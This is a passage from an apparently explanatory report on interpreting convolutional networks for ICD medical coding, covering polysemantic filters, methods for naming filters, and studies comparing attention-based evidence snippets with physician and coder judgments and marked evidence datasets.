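Published results on the same 50 codes give some idea of how much these other choices matter.

| Network | Filters | Words per filter | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 50 | 10 | 0.532 | 0.614 |
| CAML trained with code descriptions | 50 | 10 | 0.576 | 0.633 |
| Max pooling, Mullenbach and colleagues | 500 | 4 | 0.576 | 0.625 |
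| Max pooling, Hu and Teng | 500 | 4 | 0.603 | 0.652 |
| Attention, Hu and Teng | 500 | 4 | 0.593 | 0.648 |

The two max-pooling networks have the same number of filters and the same filter width, but Hu and Teng's network scored 2.7 points higher on both measures. The gain must come from the training settings or from chance. Hu and Teng's comparison leaves out the earlier max-pooling network, which already had 500 filters.

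The 500-filter attention network scored 6.1 points higher than CAML in macro-F1. CAML gained 4.4 points without extra filters when Mullenbach and colleagues added a training term that pulls each code's output weights toward a representation of its official description. They also expected CAML to do better if it were tuned for the 50-code data, and suspected that its ten-word filters suited larger datasets. Width probably helps, since the wide network missed only one code in both training runs, but how much it contributed to the improvement on the four codes is unknown. Finding out would require training networks with 50 and 500 four-word filters under identical settings, several times each.

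### Fifty filters, hundreds of codes

CAML's results on the full code set are harder to reconcile with one phrase per filter. The model has 50 filters for 8,922 codes, and its macro-F1 was 0.088. Because no code can score above 1, that average requires at least 785 codes with some correct predictions. Some of these codes may depend on combinations of generic phrases, but 50 filters that each responded to a single phrase couldn't provide a different phrase for each of 785 codes.

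The network can do this because the attention and output weights use the pattern of activations across all the filters. Suppose a network has two filters and a note has three relevant windows.

| Window | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "hyponatremia on admission" | 0.9 | 0 |
| "history of depression" | 0 | 0.9 |
| "current every day smoker" | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the hyponatremia code has the attention vector $u_\ell = (5, -5)$, the three windows score 4.5, −4.5 and 0 before the softmax, and the first window receives 99% of the attention. For the depression code, $(-5, 5)$ does the same for the second window. The tobacco code can use $(5, 5)$, which gives scores of 4.5, 4.5 and 7.0, so 86% of its attention goes to the third window. Two filters are enough to pick out three phrases here, and each filter responds to both smoking and one other phrase.

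Sharing filters among phrases makes the tobacco code's attention less sharp than the others', and each additional phrase would crowd the patterns more. A narrow network may therefore fail on some codes even though each of its filters holds several phrases. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a related trade-off in small theoretical models with limited capacity. Depending on how much each feature mattered to the loss, the models either gave many features a full dimension each or left them out. A dimension can be a direction across many units, so a code that fails in a narrow network could be a feature the network left out, and the codes that succeed needn't have a filter each.

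### Naming filters by their top phrases

The direct way to find out what a filter responds to is to run it over a large body of text and read the phrases that activate it most. Gong and Ji (2018), in *What Does a TextCNN Learn?*, did this for a network with two convolutional layers of 192 filters each. The network sorts questions into six types, such as questions about people, places or numbers. For each filter, Gong and Ji took the three phrases that activated it most and looked up the questions containing them. They labeled the filter with the questions' type if all three had the same one, and "other" if not.

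In the first layer, 97 filters had a type and 95 were "other", while in the second layer only 51 were "other". If the six types were equally common, three random questions would all share a type only 1 time in 36, so the filters had clearly specialized to some degree. Hu and Teng cite this specialization as an inspiration for their own design.

But a label of this kind describes a type of question rather than a single phrase. A filter labeled "numbers" could respond to "how many", "what year" and "how far". Some of the "other" filters responded to grammar. One, from a network trained on movie reviews, had "explores the difficult relationship" and "defuses this provocative theme" among its top phrases, which have the same sequence of parts of speech but different topics. Gong and Ji could find no function for many others.

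Gong and Ji also measured how closely filters' activations rose and fell together, using the correlation coefficient. In the first layer of the question network, filter 28 responded to phrases like "How many months" and filter 48 to phrases like "Who appointed the", and the two had practically no correlation (0.0012). Filter 14 correlated with both, at 0.57 and 0.48, and its top phrases included "How many soldiers" and "Who lives at". Gong and Ji call such a filter a bridge, and counted 42 in the first layer. One filter can therefore respond to several phrases. Several filters can also respond to the same phrase, since 165 pairs of first-layer filters had a correlation above 0.6.

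*Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (Na, Choe and colleagues, 2019) gives more support to the idea that filters specialize. It studies much deeper networks that read text character by character. For each unit (one channel of a convolutional layer), Na and colleagues collected the sentences with the highest average activation and broke them into words, phrases and parts of words. They repeated each piece until it was as long as an average sentence, ran it through the network, and kept the three pieces that activated the unit most. For one unit in a translation network, these were "legal", "law" and "legislative". In every dataset, sentences containing at least one of a unit's three pieces activated it significantly more than random sentences did.

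That is good evidence of selectivity, but the method can't show how many ideas a unit responds to, because it always returns three pieces per unit.

### Lists of top phrases from clinical networks

Two studies published such lists for networks trained on MIMIC-III notes, though neither network assigned ICD codes. The lists in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Medical Diagnosis from Admission Notes* come from six randomly selected filters of a max-pooling network that chose one of ten diagnoses. Each list has an obvious theme, such as respiratory failure or childbirth. Someone who read only these lists would probably agree with Hu and Teng.

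The themes are broader than clinical meanings, though. All ten phrases for one filter end in "chest pain", but the one with the highest activation is "was stable without chest pain", and another is "her bms no chest pain". Another filter responds to "stool" in both "black guaiac positive stool", which contains blood, and "a well formed stool", which is normal. A coder would treat these as opposite findings. The filters seem to respond to the topic, leaving the rest of the network to determine whether the finding is present.

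Yang, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Discharge Medications at Admission Time Based on Deep Learning*, trained a similar network to predict which of eight blood pressure drugs a patient would take home. They printed the top five phrases for each of eight filters. One filter's list has four phrases about end-stage kidney disease and dialysis, plus "black stools prior". Yang and colleagues count these as a single meaning, arguing that black stools are a common symptom of end-stage kidney disease. But black stools more usually suggest bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, so the filter may well respond to two things that often occur in the same patients.

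If a coding network had such a filter, a contribution would still identify the right window, since it counts whatever activated the filter. But naming the filter after only one of its phrases would be misleading. A kidney disease code has one output weight for the filter, which applies whether the window mentions dialysis or black stools. A patient with a bleeding ulcer and healthy kidneys could therefore get a higher score for kidney disease, and an explanation that mentioned only the "dialysis filter" would not show that black stools had raised the score.

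Top phrases can also mislead because they show only a filter's highest activations in one collection of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a unit in BERT, a transformer language model, that seemed to detect song titles, judging by the sentences that most activated it in one dataset. In 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, the same unit's top sentences had nothing to do with song titles, and many other units behaved similarly. All of MIMIC-III comes from one hospital, so a name that fits a filter there might not fit it elsewhere.

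### Separating strong matches from accidental ones

Jacovi and colleagues wanted to examine every phrase that matters to a filter, not just the top few, so they needed a threshold for each filter to screen out the accidental matches described earlier.

Their networks classified reviews as positive or negative. Each filter has an output weight for both classes, and they assigned it to the class with the larger weight. They then ran the network on many reviews and recorded two things for each filter: its pooled activation, and whether the network's prediction was the filter's class. For a threshold $t$, they define purity as

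$$\text{purity}(t) = \frac{\text{reviews with activation} \ge t \text{ and a matching prediction}}{\text{reviews with activation} \ge t}$$

Jacovi and colleagues gave each filter the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75. For example, if the activation of a filter assigned to the positive class reached 2.0 in 400 reviews, and the network classified 300 of them as positive, the purity at 2.0 would be 0.75.

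To test whether values below the thresholds mattered, they set those values to zero and ran the network again. On short movie reviews, this discarded about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter's threshold excluded 99.99% of its activations, so the network hardly needed that filter. This is evidence about what the network used, because they changed its values and measured the result. However, individual predictions can change even when overall accuracy doesn't fall, and a snippet has to explain an individual prediction.

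Thresholds shorten the list of snippets in an explanation. In a favorable review of a product that "fits perfectly", several filters assigned to the negative class still had to output their best matches, such as "looking and offers", and the thresholds removed these.

The 44% figure probably doesn't carry over to discharge summaries. A 1,500-word note has many more phrases that could strongly activate a filter than a one-sentence review does, so fewer of the pooled values may be accidental. The procedure would also need changes. A filter in a coding network has a separate output weight for every code, so it doesn't belong to one class. In the 50-code data, notes have 5.7 codes on average, so a typical code applies to about 11% of notes. A purity of 0.75 is much harder to reach there than in reviews, about half of which are positive. CAML has no pooled maximum to threshold, so one would have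 to set small activations to zero at every position.

### Several phrases in one filter

After removing the accidental matches, Jacovi and colleagues examined how the words in a phrase add up to an activation. As in the "bad product" example, each word's contribution depends on the filter's weights for its position in the window. One filter in a network for product reviews had its highest activation, 6.42, at "still working perfect", where the three words contributed 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62 respectively.

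This is well below the filter's maximum. Choosing the highest-scoring word in the vocabulary for each position gives "saves delight invaluable", which scores 2.52 + 2.29 + 4.19 = 9.00. Another filter scored 7.31 for "poorly designed junk" but would score 10.28 for "poorly displaying landfill", which is not a phrase people write. Across all the filters in that network, the best real phrase scored about 30% below the best possible one. A filter that stood for one phrase should come close to its maximum on that phrase, so Jacovi and colleagues looked for other explanations.

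One possibility is that a filter serves several families of phrases, each of which relies on different places in the window. To test this, they took all the phrases above a filter's threshold, described each one by its list of word scores, and grouped similar lists with a clustering algorithm that decides for itself how many groups there are. For one filter trained on business reviews, it found two, with 83% and 17% of the phrases. These are some of the phrases with the highest activations:

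| Phrase | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Total | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was super intriguing" | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | larger |
| "am so grateful" | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | larger |
| "overall very worth" | 3.84 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 9.92 | larger |
| "go wrong bringing" | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | smaller |

In the larger group, most of the activation usually comes from a word of praise at the end. In the smaller group, it comes from "go wrong" at the start, and the third word adds little. The top three phrases that Jacovi and colleagues list for this filter all belong to the larger group, so a method like Gong and Ji's, which uses only three phrases, would have missed the smaller group.

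In these reviews, "go wrong" nearly always follows "can't" or "won't", so both groups support a positive prediction. A snippet showing only "go wrong bringing" as the reason for a positive prediction would be faithful but look absurd, because "go wrong" on its own reads like a complaint.

Jacovi and colleagues write that filters often detect several families of phrases, but they show only one such filter in detail and don't count how many filters do this. In a sentiment network, a filter that detects two families does little harm if both express praise. A coding network has many more possible outcomes, so one filter's families could belong to different codes.

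Long filters may mix phrases more easily than short ones. A ten-word filter that detects "hyponatremia" needs only one of its ten positions for that word, so the weights at the other nine could respond to something else. If this is right, each of CAML's 50 filters would respond to more phrases than each of SWAM's 500, because CAML has fewer filters and they are longer. Filters of any length can be divided into word scores, at least before the nonlinear function, but clustering lists of ten scores is harder than clustering lists of three.

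### Phrases that a filter suppresses

A filter may also fall short of its maximum because some of its weights serve to exclude words. To find such cases, Jacovi and colleagues took a phrase with a high activation and searched for phrases below the threshold that differed from it by one word. In one product-review filter, the word scores for "is extremely useful" were 2.30 + 3.24 + 3.96 = 9.50. Replacing "extremely" with "not" reduced the sum to 2.30 − 3.40 + 3.96 = 2.86. The filter gives "not" a strongly negative score in that position, which cancels most of what "useful" adds.

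Max pooling usually discards "is not useful" because another window has a higher activation. The phrase then contributes nothing and appears in no snippet, even though the filter responded to it quite specifically. Jacovi and colleagues suggest listing such phrases in a filter's description and marking them in explanations of single predictions.

Coders would benefit from filters that did the same with "no evidence of", but the chest pain filter in the admission-note network doesn't appear to, since its highest-activating phrase contains "without". The task may explain the difference. In a product review, "not" reverses the right answer, so a filter that suppresses it lowers the loss. Notes that record no chest pain may still come largely from patients with heart disease, in which case a mention of chest pain is informative whether or not it is negated. One filter can't show whether coding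 networks suppress negated findings, and other filters in the same network might do so. Yang and colleagues' results can't answer this question, because they removed very common words before training, and lists of such words usually include "no" and "not".

### Later work on mixed units

Researchers have since studied mixed units in language models under the name polysemanticity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons linked to particular compound words. On a much wider range of text, these neurons also activated for a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. The paper warns against interpreting a neuron only from the examples that activate it most strongly.

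*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measured the overlap in GPT-2, an early language model. For each class in a dataset, it selected the 30% of neurons with the highest activations. The selections for positive and negative movie reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected by chance, though neurons that are highly active on any text would also add to the overlap.

Adding filters doesn't necessarily prevent one filter from representing several features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports work by Lecomte and colleagues on models with enough units to give every feature its own. Some units still ended up with several features, because the random starting weights put those features near the same unit and training left them there. Some of SWAM's 500 filters could combine features for the same reason, even if 500 were more than enough for 50 codes.

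Newer tools for describing units allow a unit to have more than one meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples texts that activate a unit at several levels near the top of its range, groups them by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. Jacovi and colleagues' clustering is similar, but it groups phrases by which words produced the activation instead of grouping whole texts by meaning. Other researchers replace the units with a learned dictionary of features.

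Most of these results concern transformers or small theoretical models, but convolutional filters are easier to examine. In CAML, a filter's activation depends on at most ten words, so one can list every window in the training data that activates it strongly. The 50-code training set has only about 12 million windows.

The one-phrase claim could therefore be tested directly. A code's score in CAML or SWAM splits by filter as well as by position:

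$$s_\ell = b_\ell + \sum_j \beta_{\ell,j}\, v_{\ell,j}, \qquad v_{\ell,j} = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\, h_{n,j}$$

If one filter stood for hyponatremia, its contribution should dominate the score for code 276.1 in notes that contain the word, and every text window that activates it above its threshold should be about low sodium. Setting its activations to zero throughout the network should also remove the code from the predictions for those notes and leave the predictions for the other 49 codes nearly unchanged. Hu and Teng's comparison of wide and narrow networks includes none of these checks.

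## Do the snippets match what physicians and coders accept as evidence?

To measure plausibility, some researchers have asked people to rate snippets. Others have taken text already marked as evidence and counted how many of its words a system highlighted.

### One physician, 100 codes

Mullenbach and colleagues ran the best-known rating study for CAML. They randomly sampled 100 predicted codes from the test notes. For each one, a physician saw the code, its official description and a fourteen-word snippet from each of the four methods described earlier, without the methods' names. He selected every snippet he felt adequately explained the code, and could mark the best ones "highly informative".

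| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the description | 48 (38–58) | 20 (12–28) |
| CAML attention | 46 (36–56) | 22 (14–30) |
| Logistic regression | 41 (31–51) | 18 (10–26) |
| Max-pooling network | 36 (27–45) | 13 (6–20) |

The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals, calculated as $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$, and reflect the chance involved in sampling 100 codes. The ranges for CAML and the max-pooling network overlap, but the physician judged both methods on the same codes, so a paired test could detect a smaller difference than comparing the ranges can. That test requires the verdict on each code, and the article gives only totals. The 10-point gap would be significant at the 5% level only if the two methods received the same verdict on at least about three quarters of the codes. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would match on about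 half. CAML's snippets were probably better than the max-pooling network's, but this study can't establish it.

It is also unclear whether the "informative" column includes the "highly informative" snippets. If it does, the physician rejected more than half of CAML's snippets. If it doesn't, he accepted 68 snippets each from CAML and word overlap. Neither reading quite supports the abstract's claim that attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment".

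The article also doesn't say which system predicted the 100 codes or how many of them were correct. If CAML predicted them, the max-pooling network had to supply snippets for some codes it would not have predicted itself. Wrong predictions would lower all four methods' numbers, because no passage could adequately explain a code that didn't apply to the patient.

Word overlap had one clear advantage, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases, about 12%, in which it returned no snippet. If these cases had counted as failures, its 48 would have fallen to about 42. CAML's number might have changed too, because a note that never uses the words of the code's description may be harder for any method. The two results would probably still have been within sampling error of each other.

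### A method that never consults the network

Word overlap doesn't use the network at all, yet its snippets did as well as CAML's in the physician's ratings. If those ratings measured how well a snippet reflects the network's computation, word overlap would have come last by a wide margin. Ratings like these therefore can't establish that a snippet is faithful, whichever method produced it.

In one of the printed examples, for code 442.84 (aneurysm of an abdominal artery), CAML and the logistic regression chose exactly the same passage, which mentions a "hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm". The two models work very differently, but the physician marked the passage informative both times because the physician was judging the text.

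Word overlap did well even though it doesn't account for what a passage means. For systolic heart failure, it selected a line reporting that the "systolic pressure is normal", presumably because of the word "systolic", and the physician rejected the line. The method succeeds when a doctor has written the diagnosis in nearly the same words as the code's description. The setup may also have helped it a little, because the physician could see the description and easily recognize a passage that repeated it.

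### Coders are stricter than lay readers

A much larger study shows how much the result depends on who rates the snippets. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, used a transformer instead of a convolutional network but kept the snippet format of four words plus five on each side. For each of 3,813 predicted codes, they extracted one snippet using the transformer's per-label attention and another using a set of simple linear models trained to imitate the transformer's predictions. Two annotators with no coding experience and six certified professional coders rated the snippets as highly informative, informative or irrelevant, without knowing which method had produced them.

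| Snippets from | Accepted by lay annotators | Accepted by professional coders |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Linear models | 57.3% | 9.4% |

"Accepted" here means rated informative or highly informative. The coders were stricter than the untrained raters with both methods, but the gap was far larger for the linear models, whose snippets were worse. Untrained raters can apparently recognize a good snippet fairly often but have trouble rejecting a bad one. This matters for any study that recruits lay raters to save money.

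Kim and colleagues also measured how far the two groups chose the same snippets. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of items in both sets by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For attention snippets, the coefficient was 39.2% for "highly informative" and 18.5% for "informative". Given each group's rating totals, assigning the ratings at random would have produced coefficients of about 23% and 19%. So the groups agreed to some extent on which snippets were highly informative, but their agreement on the middle rating was no better than chance. Kim and colleagues defined that rating loosely, counting a snippet as informative if it adequately explained the code, was related to the code's description or had a similar meaning.

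The results are hard to compare with those for CAML. The physician in the earlier study accepted at least 41% of the logistic regression's snippets, while the coders accepted 9% of the linear models' snippets, although both methods selected the four-word window with the largest weights. The studies differed in their models, codes, instructions and raters' professions. A physician may accept a clinical finding as a good reason for a diagnosis, but a coder who follows the American rules needs a provider's statement that the condition exists.

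Raters can also accept a snippet because of its context words, even when the chosen words are irrelevant. Kim and colleagues print two snippets for dental caries. The four chosen words were "and right heart catheterization" in one and "s p exploratory laparotomy" in the other ("s p" means the patient has already had the operation). Neither phrase is about teeth, but both snippets contain "dental extractions" among the context words, so a rater could reasonably accept either one. Longer snippets are more likely to include something relevant by chance, which makes them more plausible without making them more informative about the model.

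### Marking the evidence in advance

Researchers have to collect ratings again for every new method, but they can score any number of methods against evidence that people have marked once. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated ICD Coding* (Xu, Lam and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. Its system combines separate models for free text, semi-structured text and tables from MIMIC-III, and extracts key evidence for each code. On text, its evidence had a Jaccard coefficient of 0.181, compared with 0.278 for well-trained physicians. On tables, the figures were 0.311 and 0.500.

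The physicians' scores are more surprising than the system's. If two people each mark ten words and four are the same, they have marked 16 different words between them, and their coefficient is 4/16, or 0.25. By the same arithmetic, the physicians' 0.278 corresponds to sharing a little over 40% of the words, and the system's 0.181 to about 30%. A system can't be expected to match one person's marks much better than another trained person does, so its score is hard to interpret without the physicians' score for comparison.

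*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public collection of marked evidence for ICD coding. Professional coders went through the charts of 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, highlighting text and attaching a code to it. A team of two coded the stays as inpatient cases, and another team of two coded 52 of them for professional fees, which pay for doctors' work rather than the hospital's services.

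The teams followed different instructions. The inpatient team marked sufficient evidence, meaning enough to justify the code, because coders normally stop looking once they have that much. (This is unrelated to the sufficiency score, which measures faithfulness.) The professional-fee team marked complete evidence, meaning every passage that supports the code. Inpatient charts averaged 13 marks and professional-fee charts averaged 107, partly because the professional-fee team also assigned more codes. In both cases the typical mark was about two words long.

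Before starting, the coders on each team independently marked the same three charts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.53 for inpatient coding and 0.24 for professional fees. They then reviewed each other's marks, and a supervisor settled any remaining disagreements. Agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96.

Many of the initial disagreements were about where to mark the evidence. Two coders marked "idiopathic generalized neuropathy" for the same code, but in different notes. For cardiac arrest, one marked "Asystole" in the discharge summary and the other marked "cardiac arrest" in a consultation note, and both were right. Some coders also left out codes for symptoms and external causes because these aren't essential for billing. In the professional-fee team, one coder's inexperience contributed to the disagreements.

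The figures after review show that coders usually accept each other's evidence once they see it, though the figures don't measure independent agreement because the coders had already discussed the cases. A snippet is plausible if a person would accept it as evidence, but the marks record only what one person happened to choose. A snippet that misses the marks may therefore still be good evidence, and scores based on these marks tend to understate plausibility.

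Marking everything didn't solve this problem. *The Anatomy of Evidence* compares the two teams' work on 118 notes that both coded. If the professional-fee marks were complete, they should have included the inpatient marks. The teams assigned the same code in 331 cases, but the inpatient evidence was a strict subset of the professional-fee evidence in only 55. A strict subset excludes identical marks, so 55 may somewhat undercount the cases where the professional-fee marks included the inpatient ones, but it is still far below what complete marking should give.

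### How much of the marked text do the networks find?

Cheng and colleagues used the inpatient marks to test CAML and EffectiveCAN, a deeper convolutional network that also has per-label attention. They highlighted every token whose attention weight exceeded a threshold tuned on separate notes. They calculated precision, recall and F1 over tokens instead of codes, counting a highlighted token as correct if the coder had marked it.

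They also trained a version of EffectiveCAN with supervised attention. An extra term in its loss penalizes attention weights that differ from the evidence coders marked in 181 charts. The scores below are percentages on 61 test charts, averaged over three training runs, each followed by its standard deviation.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Token F1, any position | Exact-span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
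| CAML | 17.8 ± 11.3 | 27.5 ± 11.8 | 21.4 ± 12.0 | 28.5 ± 15.4 | 7.1 ± 11.8 |
| EffectiveCAN | 40.1 ± 2.3 | 33.2 ± 0.6 | 36.2 ± 0.6 | 47.7 ± 0.8 | 25.3 ± 1.3 |
| EffectiveCAN, supervised attention | 40.5 ± 3.0 | 46.3 ± 4.1 | 43.0 ± 0.2 | 56.8 ± 0.7 | 27.8 ± 0.6 |

These scores are probably lower than those a coder would give the highlights. In one example, the coder marked "Atrial fibrillation" once, and EffectiveCAN highlighted "atrial" in three places. If one of those places is inside the coder's mark, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40, although any of the three highlights would lead a coder to the diagnosis. The "any position" column fixes this problem by giving credit for a matching word anywhere in the note, but it would also count "hr" meaning "hour" as correct if the coder had marked "hr" meaning "heart rate".

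Partly highlighted phrases also lower the scores. In a sample of 50 outputs, the network with supervised attention found 30 of 33 single-token spans exactly, but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For example, it highlighted only "peptic" in "peptic ulcer disease". The coders also sometimes left out words such as "acute" or "bilateral", so even an exact match may omit details the code requires.

The evaluation covers every code the coders assigned, whether or not the network proposed it, so some of the low evidence scores may come from codes the networks had little reason to predict. The coders started from scratch and confirmed only 45% of the codes the hospital had recorded for the same stays. One reason is that over a third of the stays had no operative notes, so the coders couldn't support many of the procedure codes. Changes in coding rules since the hospital coded these stays may be another.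 Li and colleagues found that the precision of PLM-ICD's top eight codes fell from 78% to 55% when they replaced the hospital's codes with the MDACE codes.

Supervised attention raised token F1 by about 7 points but barely changed the accuracy of the codes, with a micro-F1 of 0.585 compared with 0.584. Evidently, different patterns of attention can give the same accuracy, and training can favor the one closest to the coders' marks. The network may then rely more on the marked words, or its attention may only look more convincing. Agreement with the coders' marks can't distinguish between these possibilities, especially when the network was trained to produce that agreement.

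### Same network, different snippets

CAML's standard deviations are much larger than the other models' because one of its three training runs gave far better evidence than the other two. With only three runs, the average and standard deviation nearly determine the individual scores. If the two weaker runs had similar token F1 scores, those scores were about 14 and the better run's was about 35, close to EffectiveCAN's average. On exact spans, the two weaker runs must have scored close to zero and the better one about 21.

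The runs had the same design and training notes, and differed only in their random seeds. So a snippet's plausibility depends on which trained copy of CAML produced it. The physician in the rating study judged snippets from a single copy, and another copy's snippets might have been rated much higher or lower. A hospital that retrains its network on new notes should test the snippets again, even if the accuracy of the codes hasn't changed. Reading a few snippets isn't enough to tell whether a copy generally produces plausible ones.

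Cheng and colleagues don't explain the difference, but CAML's wide filters may be part of it. A filter that detects "hyponatremia" can do so at any of the ten places in its window, and the loss doesn't depend on which one. If it detects the word in the second place in one run and in the ninth in another, the highest activation moves by seven positions. A typical mark is two words long, so this shift could turn a perfect match into no match. The two networks would have used the same word, but one would have highlighted the text next to it. A fourteen-word snippet might hide this error because it includes more of the surrounding text.

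### Near misses and extra evidence

F1 doesn't measure whether a highlight would lead a coder to the right part of the note. *The Anatomy of Evidence* therefore sorts the results into categories. An exact match highlights the same tokens that the coder marked. A proximate match includes at least one token from every passage the coder marked, and any extra tokens lie within ten tokens of a marked one. A partial match has some overlap but misses a marked passage or highlights text farther away. The remaining cases have either no overlap or no highlighted text.

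The test used the same 61 inpatient summaries, with 586 marks, but the models were versions of PLM-ICD, explained with AttInGrad instead of attention alone. The best model, trained on marked evidence, highlighted at least one correct token in about 80% of cases. Two of the paper's authors, who had basic medical knowledge, read the cases with no overlap. In about half of them, the highlighted words were equivalent to the coder's but came from elsewhere in the note. Counting these would raise the share to nearly 90%.

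Partial matching is a much easier test than the one that produced an F1 in the forties, because a match can consist of one correct token and a dozen irrelevant ones. The results still suggest that current transformers usually highlight something a coder could use. They don't show much about CAML, whose attention matched far fewer of the marked words in the MDACE tests.

The models also highlighted words the coders hadn't marked. For hypertension, they sometimes added "ACE", part of the name of a class of blood pressure drugs, and for shingles they added the antiviral drug acyclovir. For depressive disorder, they highlighted "anxiety" as well as "depression". *The Anatomy of Evidence* questions whether drugs should count as evidence, because doctors can prescribe the same drug for different conditions. That is a good reason for a coder to leave the drug out, but if the model relied on the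 drug name, removing it from the display would make the explanation more plausible and less faithful.

Even a coder's own mark can be a poor snippet. For a history of nicotine dependence, one coder marked only "in the distant past", which makes no sense without the rest of the sentence about smoking. Coders used 19 different strings in the 20 marks for that code, but only 8 in the 133 marks for hypertension. A network is likely to find the hypertension evidence much more easily, so an average over all codes depends heavily on which codes are common.

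The same data help explain why word overlap did so well with the physician. The coders' evidence shares almost no words with the official description for most codes, but is nearly identical to it for some, such as snoring or pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart). This comparison counts every code once, however often it occurs, while a random sample of predictions contains mostly common codes. A fourteen-word snippet is also more likely to include the right phrase than a two-word mark.

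A high probability didn't guarantee a match either, so a coder can't assume that the snippet shown with a confident prediction is the one another coder would have chosen. For the model trained on marked evidence, the average probability was 0.61 for codes with an exact match, 0.69 for those with a partial match and 0.47 for those with none. The probabilities varied widely within each group.

### Text picked by a language model

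Li and colleagues built a newer set of marked evidence from 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with ICD-10 codes. Unlike the MDACE coders, their annotators received the hospital's codes and looked for text to support them. One annotator with a bachelor's degree in medicine marked all 150 summaries, and another with a master's degree marked some of the codes in 13 of them as a check. Their instructions were to mark all supporting text, so the marks are longer and more numerous than in MDACE, with about 36 per summary and more than five tokens in each.

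The two annotators' marks had a token F1 of 53 and a span F1 of 32. Where one marked "rib fractures", the other marked "Right-sided rib fractures". The annotators found no support for about 8% of the codes. Li and colleagues attribute this mostly to mistakes by the hospital's coders, but some of the evidence may be in other documents. In MDACE, about 13% of the inpatient evidence was outside the discharge summaries.

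The datasets also differ in what counts as evidence. For long-term use of drugs that prevent blood clots, an example from MDACE marks only "plavix 75mg". In a comparable summary, Li and colleagues' annotator marked every mention of Plavix, aspirin and clopidogrel, as well as a sentence about the patient declining a heart procedure. Highlighting that sentence would raise a network's score on Li and colleagues' dataset but lower it on MDACE.

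They compared the marks with the attention of CAML and PLM-ICD and with the passages that language models copied out when given a note and one of its codes. These are the token F1 scores on 64 summaries, in percent:

| Source of the text | Same position | Any position |
|---|---|---|
| CAML attention | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 30.1 | 37.3 |

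The gap is real but exaggerated. CAML's score counts 150,968 highlighted tokens, although the annotators had marked only 11,428. Even if CAML had highlighted every marked token, so many extra ones would have limited its F1 to

$$\frac{2 \times 11{,}428}{150{,}968 + 11{,}428} = 14.1\%.$$

Gemini highlighted 27,639 tokens, so its limit was 58%. Li and colleagues describe CAML's setting as the 200 tokens with the most attention, but the numbers match those they list for the top 10% of each note.

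The position matching also seems to be flawed. With 90% of the tokens in each note highlighted, CAML's recall should have been about 90% or higher, but it was 53%, and PLM-ICD's was 34%. Highlighting more text sometimes even reduced the number of correct tokens, which can't happen if each larger selection contains the smaller one. Some of the marked words probably didn't line up with the models' tokens. The scores that ignore position are probably more reliable, and Gemini is still far ahead on those.

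Highlighting less text can raise token F1 even when the system finds no more evidence. Li and colleagues gave Gemini some of the annotators' marks as examples and repeated the test for the five most common codes. For hypertension, Gemini's token F1 rose from 27 to 54. The number of correct tokens hardly changed, from 92 to 88, but the total highlighted fell from 526 to 182, so the examples mainly taught Gemini how much text the annotators tended to mark.

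A hospital could use Gemini's passages to help coders check a network's codes if it presented them as supporting text found separately, not as the network's reasons. However, a language model asked to support a code may look for support even if the code is wrong. The test doesn't measure this risk because all its codes came from hospital records.

Li and colleagues then used Gemini's passages to train other models. Adding them to PLM-ICD's training, in much the same way as supervised attention, raised the match with human marks by only about one point and had little effect on the accuracy of the codes. A different model, which labels passages directly with codes, had a span F1 of 26.5, compared with Gemini's 18.2 on the same summaries. But its codes were less accurate than those of a PLM-ICD trained for comparison, with a macro-F1 of 53.5 against 61.1.

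## Do the snippets show what the network relied on?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test whether the network relied on a snippet. For a single code $\ell$, a note $x$ and a snippet $r$, both can be calculated from the code's probability:

$$\text{Comp}_\ell(r) = \hat{y}_\ell(x) - \hat{y}_\ell(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{Suff}_\ell(r) = \hat{y}_\ell(x) - \hat{y}_\ell(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the note without the snippet. A faithful snippet should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

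Deleting any passage may move the prediction a little, so the result needs a comparison with random words. One deletes $M$ passages of the same length from random places in the same note and subtracts their average effect:

$$\text{Comp}_\ell(r) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{Comp}_\ell(r_m)$$

The random words should be consecutive if the snippet's words are. Every word lies in ten of CAML's ten-word windows, so deleting 200 consecutive words affects 209 windows. Deleting 200 scattered words can affect up to 2,000 windows, more than an average discharge summary has.

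### Repeated evidence

The made-up max-pooling network gave its note a probability of 0.60 for hyponatremia. Window Q, "hyponatremia on admission", contributed the most, through filters 2 and 3. Suppose the note mentions hyponatremia again further down, in a window that activates those filters at 0.85 and 0.80. Max pooling ignores these values as long as Q is there, because Q's activations are 0.9. Once Q is gone, the second mention takes its place:

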